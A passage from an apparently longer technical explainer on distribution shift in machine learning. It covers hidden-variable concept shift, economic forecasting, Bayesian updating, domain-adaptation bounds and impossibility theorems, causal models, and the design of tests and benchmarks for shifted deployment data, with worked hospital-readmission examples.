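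Outside the support of P, f_P* is arbitrary, so the distribution error has no definite value. Suppose a model is trained on data from hospital A, which contain only adults, and used at another hospital where one in five patients is a child and 30% of the children return. Predicting "return" is wrong for 70% of the children and predicting "no return" is wrong for 30%, so the children add either 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 8 percentage points to the distribution error or nothing, depending on which prediction f_P* makes. A fitted model will still make a prediction for each child, and the hospital can measure the model's performance drop in the usual way. But these predictions come from the form of the model, and Federici and colleagues point out that training data give no guarantee about them without further assumptions.

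The missing inputs may be unusual combinations of familiar features. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) mentions image classifiers that rely on background color. Suppose every training photograph of a cow has a green background and no other training photograph does. A rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the background are then equally good under P, but they disagree about a cow on a beach. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) constructs a case in which no amount of training data, even with unlabelled deployment data, would show which of two features to use. A few labelled deployment examples would be enough, because they only have to rule out one of the two.

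### How a hidden variable changes P(Y|X)

P(Y|X) can change even if every cause of the outcome works as it did before. Take patients with identical records, x, some of whom live alone. The records do not show which ones. Let U be 1 for those who live alone and 0 for the rest. The probability of return given the records is an average over the two groups:

P(Y = 1|x) = P(Y = 1|x, U = 1) P(U = 1|x) + P(Y = 1|x, U = 0) P(U = 0|x)

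Suppose the risk is 50% for patients who live alone and 10% for the others, at every hospital. If 20% of the training patients live alone,

P(Y = 1|x) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 18%.

If 60% of the deployment patients live alone,

Q(Y = 1|x) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 34%.

The risk within each group is the same, but a predictor that sees only x faces a concept shift.

The distribution error again depends on the loss. Under zero-one loss, "no return" remains the best prediction, so the distribution error is zero and the rise in error from 18% to 34% is unavoidable given these records. Under squared loss, the distribution error is 0.16² = 0.0256. If a missed return has a loss of 3 and a needless call a loss of 1, staff should call any patient whose risk exceeds 25%. Using the old predictor's estimate of 18%, they would call no one, for an expected loss of 3 × 0.34 = 1.02 per patient. Calling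 everyone would reduce this to 0.66, so the distribution error is 0.36.

If the hospitals recorded who lives alone (U), the same change would be a covariate shift. The best predictor would output 50% for patients who live alone and 10% for the others at both hospitals, so it would have no distribution error. Its squared loss in deployment would be 0.186, compared with 0.25 for the old predictor without U. Recording U would prevent only part of the drop in performance, because patients who live alone are harder to predict and there are more of them in deployment.

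*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) examines the more general case in which U affects both the inputs and the outcome. A change in how common each value of U is can then alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once. P(X, Y|U) stays fixed, but nobody can check this in data that lack U. The paper's example is predicting who receives food stamps in different American states, where the eligibility rules differ. In its simulations, the outcome rose with X within each environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Adding a recorded variable that carried information about U improved predictions in new environments.

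Unrecorded variables of this kind are probably common. In medicine, U may be a treatment decision, because health records reflect clinicians' judgments and actions as well as the patient's condition (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*).

### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning became common. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one economic policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect (the Lucas critique). A standard example is that, in some periods, unemployment has tended to be low when inflation was high. One explanation is that firms mistake a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products, and hire more workers. If a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms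 come to expect it and stop making the mistake, so the relation in the old data disappears. In the notation above, policy is a U that hardly varied in the training data.

Lucas considered changes that follow from a new policy. Hendry and Mizon (2014), in *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, consider unexpected shifts from any outside source. They distinguish these shifts from ordinary random variation and from outliers, and analyze how each affects forecasts. Random variation corresponds to unavoidable error. An unexpected change in a mean, which economists call a location shift, produces distribution error.

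Suppose yearly inflation varies independently around a mean of 2%, with a standard deviation of one point. Under squared loss, the best forecast is 2%, and its expected loss is 1. If the mean moves to 6%, the same forecast has an expected loss of 1 + 4² = 17. A forecaster who knew the new mean would still have an expected loss of 1, so the other 16 is distribution error. More data from the earlier period would only have confirmed the forecast of 2%.

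*Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) applies the argument to the theorems that make conditional expectations attractive. When the distribution stays the same over time, the conditional expectation is unbiased and has the smallest mean squared error, even if the forecaster's information is incomplete. By the law of iterated expectations, its average also equals the average outcome. After a shift, both results can fail for an expectation calculated from the old distribution. In the example of patients who live alone, the average prediction remains 18% while the average outcome is 34%.

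Hendry concludes that location shifts make these theorems irrelevant to the real world. This seems too strong for quiet periods, when the old distribution is still a good approximation, but it is more persuasive for crises. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *why standard macro models fail during crises* notes that standard models failed to predict the 2008 financial crisis and often produced poor advice for policymakers during it.

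### Does Bayesian updating solve the problem?

A Bayesian might reply that we should not deploy f_P*. A Bayesian forecaster starts with prior probabilities for the possible relations between inputs and outcomes, revises them as evidence arrives, and averages over whatever remains uncertain. Such a forecaster should notice a change and adapt to it, but whether it does depends on what the prior allows.

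In the earlier example, the patients' risk of returning rises from 18% to 34%. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 training cases, of which 1,800 returned, and then sees 50 deployment cases, of which 17 returned. A Bayesian who is unsure of the rate but certain that it never changes will pool all the cases. With a flat prior, the prediction moves from 18.0% to 1,817 / 10,050 = 18.1%. Even after 1,000 deployment cases with 340 returns, the prediction is only 19.5%. More training data would make the adjustment even slower.

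Now suppose the forecaster had given a 10% probability to a move from 18% to 34%. The prediction before any deployment outcomes is 0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 34% = 19.6%. The 50 outcomes are about 38 times as probable under a rate of 34% as under 18%. This raises the probability of a change from 10% to 81%, and the prediction to 31%. Updating works well here only because the prior included roughly the right change. If the prior had allowed only for a fall in the rate, the prediction would have stayed close to 18%. Even this forecaster's predictions for the first patients were far off, because they were made before any outcomes were known.

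A suitable prior can also help before deployment. In the two-feature example, let c be the probability that B's match rate has changed from 90% to 20%. B's expected match rate is then 0.9 − 0.7c, which falls below A's 75% once c exceeds about 21%. Following A is the best choice when c is between about 21% and 93%. In effect, the Bayesian replaces P with a mixture of possible deployment distributions and finds the best predictor for that mixture.

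Data from a single environment cannot supply c, but records from many hospitals can if the next hospital resembles them. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) studies a method that learns its prior from earlier tasks. The method chooses a prior for each task based on the task's position in a mathematical space. The paper bounds the difference in risk between the prior chosen for a new task and the prior for the average earlier task. This bound grows in proportion to the distance between the two tasks, so the guarantee weakens as the new task becomes less familiar.

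Practical approximations, such as ensembles, have the same weakness. An ensemble averages the predictions of separately trained models. According to Zhao, ensembles of neural networks often improve calibration under moderate shift, but can still make wrong predictions with high confidence when the meaning of the inputs or the task changes severely. If all the models learned to rely on B, their agreement is no evidence that B still matches the outcome.

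## Judging what the training data can guarantee

A Bayesian forecaster does well if the prior gives enough weight to the change that actually occurs. A guarantee is more demanding because it must bound the deployment risk for every Q that meets a stated condition. The simplest condition is that Q is close to P.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

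TV(P, Q) = max over events S of |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − Q(x, y)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. A change from P to Q can raise a predictor's expected loss only by moving probability from cases with a low loss to cases with a high one, and the total probability that moves is TV(P, Q). For a loss between 0 and 1, therefore,

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ≤ TV(P, Q).

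Applying this inequality to both f_P* and f_Q* limits the distribution error as well:

R_Q(f_P*) ≤ R_P(f_P*) + TV(P, Q) ≤ R_P(f_Q*) + TV(P, Q) ≤ R_Q(f_Q*) + 2 TV(P, Q)

The middle step holds because no predictor has a lower risk under P than f_P*.

In the two-feature example, feature B matches the outcome 90% of the time under P and 20% under Q. No event changes more in probability, so the distance is 0.70. The risk of following B rises from 0.10 to 0.80, the largest performance drop the bound allows. The actual distribution error is 0.60, but the limit on it is 1.4, which is useless because no risk can exceed 1. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) gives a version for fitted models that measures the change in the inputs separately from the change in the labels and adds a term that shrinks as the training sample grows.

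Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that total variation also can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If hospital records are so detailed that no two are alike, two samples from the same hospital will have no record in common, and a naive estimate of the distance will be 1. The distance also covers every possible event, including events that make no difference to any rule the hospital might use.

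### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

To avoid both problems, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider only the rules in a chosen family H, such as all linear classifiers. For yes-or-no outcomes and zero-one loss, every rule f in H satisfies

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D_H + λ.

R_P(f) is the training risk, which we can estimate on held-out data from P. D_H measures how far the inputs have moved between P and Q. Two rules in H may disagree on a different share of inputs under P than under Q, and D_H is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) for any rule h in H.

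The proof compares f with this best joint rule h. In deployment, f can be wrong only where h is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h) plus their disagreement rate under Q. Their disagreement rate under Q is at most D_H higher than under P. Under P, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h). Adding these terms gives the bound.

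An analyst can estimate D_H without outcomes by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. In the two-feature example, let H contain every rule that uses those features. The best classifier guesses "deployment" whenever the features disagree. It is wrong for 30% of the training inputs and 35% of the deployment inputs, so D_H = 1 − 0.30 − 0.35 = 0.35. The best joint rule is to follow A, which has a risk of 0.25 under both distributions, so λ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The bound on the deployment risk of following B is 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.95, and the actual risk is 0.80.

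Without deployment outcomes, the analyst would know only the first two terms, which add up to 0.45. An analyst who assumed that λ was negligible would conclude that the risk was at most 0.45, although the rule is wrong 80% of the time. If λ is large, no rule in the family works well on both P and Q, and Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues conclude that we then cannot expect to find a good rule for Q by training on P alone.

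Sampling error adds a further margin. For a linear classifier with nine inputs, this margin is about 0.57 at 95% confidence with 10,000 unlabelled cases from each distribution, and about 0.07 with a million. These are worst-case figures, but they show why people use the bound more often to reason about shift than to certify a particular model.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) study algorithms that see labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. They consider three assumptions: the inputs are close (small D_H), some rule in H does well under both distributions (small λ), and P(Y|X) does not change (covariate shift). The first two are enough together, but they prove that no such algorithm can rely on covariate shift in place of either one.

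Closeness and covariate shift together do not guarantee a low error rate in deployment. Suppose that the training inputs are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on up to 1, all with outcome 0, and the deployment inputs are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. The family H consists of threshold rules, which predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Any two such rules disagree only on an interval, and every interval holds almost the same share of both sets of inputs, so D_H is close to zero. Covariate shift holds trivially, since no input occurs in both sets. But the deployment outcomes might all be 0 or all be 1, and the algorithm would receive the same data in either case. The error rates of any rule it outputs add up to 100% across the two cases, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

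Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that giving each missing input a tiny probability would remove the mismatch in support without changing this result in practice. Under covariate shift with shared support, the distribution error of f_P* is zero, but finding f_P* may take an enormous sample. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled deployment cases, which are often much cheaper to obtain.

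A good joint rule and covariate shift are not enough either. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with outcome 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and outcome 1 elsewhere, while all the deployment inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold rule for the training data predicts 0 for everything above 0.7. If the algorithm gives more weight to training cases that resemble deployment cases, it will predict 1 everywhere instead. The weighted rule is then right on every deployment case if the deployment outcomes are all 1 and wrong on every case if they are all 0, while the unweighted rule has the opposite results. Both possibilities are consistent with covariate shift if the training and deployment points above 0.9 alternate, as in the previous example.

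### Matched representations can still fail

The bound inspired many methods for reducing D_H. They train a neural network to transform the inputs into a representation in which training and deployment cases look alike, and fit a rule to the transformed training data. If the fit is good and the representations match, R_P(f) and D_H are both small.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple example in which this makes matters worse. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the outcome is 1 above −½. Deployment inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the outcome is 1 below 1½. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect for both. Adding 1 to every training input and subtracting 1 from every deployment input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But the outcome is now 1 above ½ for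 training cases and below ½ for deployment cases. Any rule that uses only the new representation is therefore right for one set wherever it is wrong for the other, so a rule that is perfect in training is always wrong in deployment. The transformation has raised λ from 0 to 1, which the analyst cannot detect without deployment outcomes.

Matching representations also causes errors when the outcome frequencies differ. Suppose that 10% of training patients and 30% of deployment patients have flu. If the representations match perfectly, any rule based on them predicts flu for the same share of both groups, so its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least 20%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general but looser lower bound, which gives only about 2% here. In their experiments on recognizing handwritten and photographed digits, accuracy on the deployment data rose quickly during the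 first few rounds of training, then gradually fell while accuracy on the training data continued to improve.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) explain in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that covariate shift can hold for the original inputs but not for their representation, because a transformation that merges inputs with different outcomes has the same effect as leaving a variable out of the records. In their example, two representations match the training and deployment distributions equally well and allow perfect training accuracy, but one produces a rule that is always right in deployment and the other a rule that is always wrong.

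Despite these results, a model may still work when the distance is large. For example, a classifier that relies only on an animal's shape may work on photographs with entirely new backgrounds, even though the total variation distance is 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore assume, instead of closeness, that some transformation of the inputs makes the two tasks agree. Training data alone are then enough if every transformation that preserves the best possible training accuracy also carries over to deployment. Their theory assumes this relation between the tasks, so evidence for it would still have to come from outside the training data.

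### Mismatched support and random shifts

Newer bounds deal with a problem that closeness in total variation cannot handle. If the training patients are all 60 years old and the deployment patients are all 70, the distance is 1, and concept shift is undefined because no age occurs in both groups. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* solves this by pairing each training case with nearby deployment cases, choosing the pairs so that the average distance between their inputs is about as small as possible. This method is called optimal transport, and a small added penalty ensures that there is only one best pairing. The paper then compares the outcome distributions within pairs, a measure that Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, call γ*-concept shift. The bound is

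R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + a × (input distance) + b × (outcome difference within pairs),

where a is the most that the loss can change, through the prediction, per unit of input distance, and b is the most that it can change per unit of difference in the outcome.

Suppose the prediction changes by at most 0.01 per year of age, the return rate is 20% at 60 and 25% at 70, and the loss is the absolute difference between outcome and prediction. The deployment risk is then at most 10 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.15 higher than the training risk. The bound requires predictions to change gradually with the inputs, so it does not apply to a yes-or-no classifier on continuous inputs, whose answer jumps at the cutoff.

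Estimating the outcome difference also requires labelled deployment data, so the method is better at measuring a shift than at predicting its effect beforehand. Noisy outcomes bias this estimate upward. Two samples from hospital A, with no shift between them, would show an apparent outcome difference of about 0.27 because patients with the same record often have different outcomes. According to the paper, this bias should be small in most applications, but it would not be small for readmissions. In the paper's test, a model trained on one enzyme family predicted the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state in 179 other families, and its errors were generally just below the estimated bounds.

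A different approach is to stop preparing for the worst case. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Learning under random distributional shifts*, assume that P(Y|X) changes through many small, unrelated causes. Each probability p moves up or down at random, with an average change of zero and a variance of κp(1 − p), where κ is the strength of the shift. Under squared loss, this gives a simple formula for a single shift:

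Expected distribution error = κ × unavoidable squared error under P

At hospital A the unavoidable squared error is 0.134. If κ is 0.01, the expected distribution error is only 0.0013, and the typical change in the return rate is about three percentage points for patients with no earlier admissions and five for the most frequently admitted. Better inputs also reduce the expected distribution error, because they leave less unexplained variation for a shift to act on.

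Bansak and colleagues use the model to predict long-term outcomes for asylum seekers in the Netherlands and for children in an American early education program. Short-term outcomes were available for every group, but long-term outcomes were available only for older groups. They estimated the link between the two from the older groups and applied it to the more recent ones. This gave a substantially lower mean squared error than predicting from older data alone or from short-term outcomes alone.

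*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) argues that a random-shift model suits replication studies at several sites, where staff try to follow the same protocol but small differences arise. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) uses several datasets to derive prediction intervals for quantities in the deployment distribution. However, *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) acknowledges that the underlying model is a strong assumption. The home visits at hospital B lowered one group's return rate by 30 points, about six times the typical change in the example above. Under a random-shift model, a change that large would be practically impossible, yet it had an ordinary cause that the staff knew about.

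### When adapting requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must know to adapt successfully to many shifts. Their agent sees some facts about a case, learns what shift has occurred, and makes a decision. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best decision rule under that shift. A causal model is a diagram of which variables affect which, plus the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes.

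The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. Mixtures apply several interventions with given probabilities. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal model of every variable that influences the utility. If the agent has a small regret, its decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under these shifts.

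The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. The patients in the earlier example have a 50% risk of return if they live alone. Suppose that flagging a patient is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 25%. We tell the agent that an intervention makes a share w of patients live alone and prevents all the others from returning. The average risk is then 0.5w, so an optimal agent starts flagging patients once w passes 50%. An observer can use this switching point to calculate the risk for patients who live alone, 0.25 / 0.50 = 50%, without seeing any patient data.

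The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility. Richens and Everitt expect that the result extends to decisions that do.
- The best decision rule is not the same under every distribution.
- Each variable has a finite number of values, and the model includes all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.
- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables.
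- The task is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a variable affects the outcome without ever changing the best decision.

An ordinary predictor that faces one shift does not meet these conditions. In the two-feature example, following A has a risk of 0.25 both before and after the shift, whether A causes the outcome or the outcome causes A. A predictor may therefore do well after one shift without a causal model, so good performance is not evidence that it has one. A fixed predictor also applies the same rule under every shift, so it cannot be optimal under all of them if the best rule varies.

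The theorem also does not imply that training on more data will produce a causal model. The data must contain enough information to identify one, and Richens and Everitt point out that P(X, Y) alone generally does not show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Someone who wants a model to adapt to both covariate shift and label shift must first determine which is the cause. Similarly, Bellot, Richens and Everitt show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observing an agent's behavior in familiar conditions generally gives only bounds on how it will act after a shift, even if we assume the agent is competent.

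### Assumptions to defend before trusting a guarantee

Each kind of guarantee requires the user to defend a different claim about the deployment setting.

| Basis of the guarantee | Claim to defend | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The joint distribution will change by no more than a stated amount | Knowledge of which cases a change can affect |
| Ben-David bound | One rule in the family works well in both settings | Labelled deployment cases, since any rule's combined risk is an upper limit on λ |
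| Optimal transport | Predictions change gradually with the inputs, and similar cases have similar outcomes in both settings | Limits on the model's sensitivity, and labelled cases from both settings |
| Random shifts | Changes are small, numerous and without a common direction | Records from several earlier sites or years |
| Causal model | The diagram is right, and the shift changes only the stated parts of it | Experiments and knowledge of how the data arise |

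Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that a useful assumption should be one that a subject expert can judge, and that few common assumptions meet this standard. Staff at hospital B could not be expected to know λ, but they could say that the home visits reach only the most frequently admitted 10% of patients and that the hospitals are otherwise alike. This limits the total variation distance to 0.10, so the error rate of hospital A's rule can rise by at most ten percentage points. If the staff also know that the visits lower the return rate by no more than 30 points, the limit falls to three points, which is how much the error rate actually rose.

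## Testing for shift before deployment

Staff at hospital B could limit the possible damage from the home visits because they knew which patients the visits reached. Developers seldom know that much about a new setting, but they often have data from several years, sites or groups. They can train a model on some of these environments and test it on others to measure how much its risk rises under differences that have already occurred.

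### Splitting the data

The split between training and test data should imitate the gap between training and deployment. A hospital that wants to predict next year's readmissions should train on earlier years and test on the latest one. A company that sells its model to new hospitals should hold out whole hospitals, because a random split of the pooled records would put patients from every hospital in both sets. If the mix of patients may change, the developer should score each group separately. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) combine these designs in *WILDS*, where they train models on satellite images from before a certain year and score them on later images, region by region. The delay between the training and test data should also be realistic. If a model needs a year of approvals before use, a test on the month right after the training data is too easy.

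Developers can also sort cases by a trait that worries them and hold out the extreme ones. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) do this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* with about 45,000 driving scenes from the company Waymo. For one test, they count how many road users in each scene are irrelevant to the car's decisions. They hold out the 15% of scenes with the most, then delete those road users from them. Ideally, this should not affect the predictions for the car. This kind of test examines one weakness and does not predict the error in ordinary traffic.

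Developers need to choose settings, such as the complexity of the model, on data separate from the final test data. A hospital could choose them using its 2024 records, then test the final model once on its 2025 records. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method for unseen environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings.

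Test information can also leak in through a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a large general dataset. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights. If the pretraining data included images similar to the test images, the test environment is not really unseen.

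### Comparing with a model from the deployment side

A rise in error does not show whether the model learned the wrong relation or the new cases are simply harder. To find out, the developer can train a reference model, g, on data from the deployment side and score both models on the same fresh deployment cases:

R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = [R_Q(f) − R_Q(g)] + [R_Q(g) − R_P(f)]

The first bracket is what training on deployment data would have gained, which estimates the distribution error if both models are close to the best for their own data. The second is mostly the change in difficulty. In the earlier examples, hospital B had home visits and hospital C had sicker patients:

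| Hospital | Error of A's rule | Error of the best local rule | Rise from 17.5% at A | Excess over the local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20.5% | 16.5% | 3 points | 4 points |
| C | 25% | 25% | 7.5 points | 0 |

Judged by the rise alone, C looks like the worse failure, but retraining would help only at B.

For a fair comparison, both models should be of the same type, have the same number of training cases, and be tuned with equal care. If g has only 500 training cases and f has 50,000, g may do badly for lack of data, which would hide a real distribution error. When the future site has no labelled data yet, a held-out site can stand in for it, with half of its cases used to train g and the other half to test both models.

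Testing both models on the same cases also reduces the amount of data needed. At hospital B, the two rules give different predictions only for the 10% of patients with three or more admissions. With 1,000 test patients, the standard error of the four-point difference is about 1.0 point if both rules are tested on the same patients, and 1.7 points if each is tested on its own sample.

### The worst group as well as the mean

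Average accuracy can hide a serious failure. In Koh and colleagues' example, a model that identifies land use from satellite images is right for 55.3% of images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. An aid agency working in Africa needs the lower figure. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that researchers usually measure performance on the worst group when a dataset tests changes in the mix of groups, and average performance when it tests unseen environments. Most developers should report both, since they rarely know which kind of shift their model will face.

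The lowest group score is partly due to chance, however. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten groups and the developer tests 100 cases from each, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 74%. The developer should therefore choose the groups in advance, report the margin of error for each, and confirm a bad result on fresh cases.

### Choosing settings when periods differ

A single validation year may be unusual, so developers often use several. In sliding-window cross-validation, each fold trains on h consecutive periods and validates on the next m. Ten years of data with h = 3 and m = 2 give six folds. The developer averages each setting's error over the folds, picks the setting with the lowest average, and refits the model on the latest h periods. No fold includes the final test period.

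The usual average counts the oldest fold as much as the newest. Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, studies what happens if fold k has a weight w_k instead, with weights that add up to one. The paper bounds the extra deployment risk of the chosen setting compared with the best available one. In simplified form,

extra risk ≤ Σ w_k × (drift and fitting error of fold k) + c × √(Σ w_k²).

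A fold's drift measures how far its periods are from the recent training window and from deployment, in total variation distance. Moving weight to recent folds reduces the drift term if distributions move further apart with time. The last term is the noise from validating on limited samples, and c shrinks as the number of cases per period grows. The square root is 1/√K with K equal weights and 1 with all the weight on the latest fold, so putting all the weight there makes the noise term √K times as large.

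The half-life rule is a compromise that halves a fold's weight for every h periods of age. If h is 5 and the record is long, it is about as noisy as weighting 14 folds equally. In a simulation where the useful input changed slowly over 160 periods, equal weights tended to select the worst of four settings. Weights that decayed somewhat faster than the half-life rule did best, and their extra risk was about a third of that from using the latest fold alone.

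Baranovski then compares the three schemes on two real datasets, using regressions on one characteristic at a time. In American earnings data from 1975 to 2025, the best single predictor of hourly pay changed from sex to education in 1983, and the change lasted. With 2,000 workers per year, using only the latest fold led to the earliest switch to education, followed by the half-life rule in 1988 and equal weights in 1990. With 100 workers or fewer per year, the latest fold was so noisy that using it alone produced three to four times as much extra risk as the half-life rule.

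Data on flight delays from 2010 to 2025 gave the opposite result. The hour of departure was the best predictor in 137 of 186 months. In the others, a different predictor was slightly better, usually for only a month or two. With at least 250 flights per month, weighting the folds equally worked best and using only the latest fold worked worst. Using only the latest fold still did worse when every fold included all the flights in its months, so the cause was how briefly each change lasted rather than noise.

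These results support giving recent folds more weight when changes last and each period has many cases, and equal weights when changes soon reverse. The half-life rule is a reasonable default when it is unclear which applies. It was never the worst of the three on either record, although with 250 flights per month its extra risk was 2.4 times that of the best decay rate. The bound indicates only direction, because its noise terms alone were about 200 times the observed extra risk. It also requires the developer to fix the weights before seeing the data.

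### Benchmarks from 2019 to 2023

The best-known early test was the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, in which accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on new images. They used Flickr photos from about the same years as the originals. To make the two sets equally difficult, they matched them on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that an image shows the labelled object.

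Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had rated each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The original images, unlike the new candidates, had already passed a quality filter. If a candidate and an original both scored 75%, the candidate's true frequency was probably lower than that and the original's higher. In a simple model from the paper, with ten raters per image, 29% of the matched images are in effect draws from the unfiltered pool.

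Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image in ImageNet and its replication, ImageNet-v2. On average, 85.2% of workers judged that an original image matched its label, compared with 80.7% for a new image. The replication was meant to match the original on this frequency, but the matching relied on noisy estimates, which introduced a bias. After correcting for it, the researchers could not account for 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in model accuracy, so most of the drop came from harder test images. A hospital that matches patients from two sites on a noisy severity score could make the same mistake.

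Later benchmarks used shifts that had arisen naturally. Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets, including tissue slides from five hospitals and wildlife photographs from 323 cameras. Models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse on the shifted data in all ten. However, the researchers included only datasets with a large drop in performance, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate how often shifts reduce performance. They left out datasets whose shifts caused no appreciable drop, such as street scenes from different locations and Yelp reviews from different users and years.

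Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, studied gradual change with five datasets, again chosen because performance fell. One task was to predict readmission within 15 days, with training records from 2008 to 2013 and test records from later years. They used a single split date and also a stream, in which they trained a model at each date and tested it on the next few periods. Performance fell by 20% on average under both designs. They reported performance in the worst period as well as the average.

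Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They tuned each model over 100 trials, using only validation data from the training distribution. Well-tuned standard models lost between 1.25 points of accuracy, when predicting income in a new region, and 34.5 points, when predicting students' answers at new schools. They lost 5.9 points when predicting 30-day readmission of diabetic patients from a different admission source.

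Models tended to lose more accuracy where the frequency of the outcome had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. If the inputs carried no information and the outcome's frequency rose from 10% to 40%, even the best model's error rate would rise from 10% to 40%. Gardner and colleagues measure the difference between each model's accuracy before and after the shift, which does not separate unavoidable loss from distribution error.

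### Results from 2026

Newer models score higher on some of these tests, but gaps remain. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables. Given a new table, they use its labelled rows as context and predict the labels of the others without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three of the datasets that Gardner and colleagues used, in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

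Models from the TabPFN family generally scored highest both before and after the shift. The gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.060, with the largest in predicting high blood lead in children when household poverty differed. Loza and colleagues state that every model did worse after the shift, but their breakdown includes a few slight improvements. They also conclude that pretraining on real tables gives no extra robustness. The evidence for this is weak because they class the model TabFM as pretrained on real data but describe its training tables as synthetic.

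These gaps aren't directly comparable to the much larger loss of 22.6 points of accuracy that standard models suffered on one of the same datasets (home-equity loans), because the models differ and the gaps are in ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC depends only on how scores are distributed within each class, so a pure label shift leaves it unchanged even if the probabilities are badly wrong. A bank that approves loans using a fixed score cutoff should test the loss from decisions at that cutoff.

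*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The researchers asked ten models whether a given object was in a photograph, a question that guessing would get right half the time. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 92% accurate on ordinary cases and 65% accurate on the hardest. The share of objects it detected fell from 96% to 71%, a drop that matters in uses such as driving, where missing a pedestrian could be fatal.

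However, the researchers selected these cases for difficulty. They used two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the name of an object in it, and counted a case as hard if both models flagged it. Typical examples are objects in the background or with an unusual appearance. A half-hidden pedestrian would probably be hard even for a model trained on such pictures, and Lin and colleagues have no such model for comparison, so the 27-point gap can't be read as distribution error. Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest cases from 64% to 73% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary ones from 92% to 78%, so developers should test a model with the prompts they will use in deployment.

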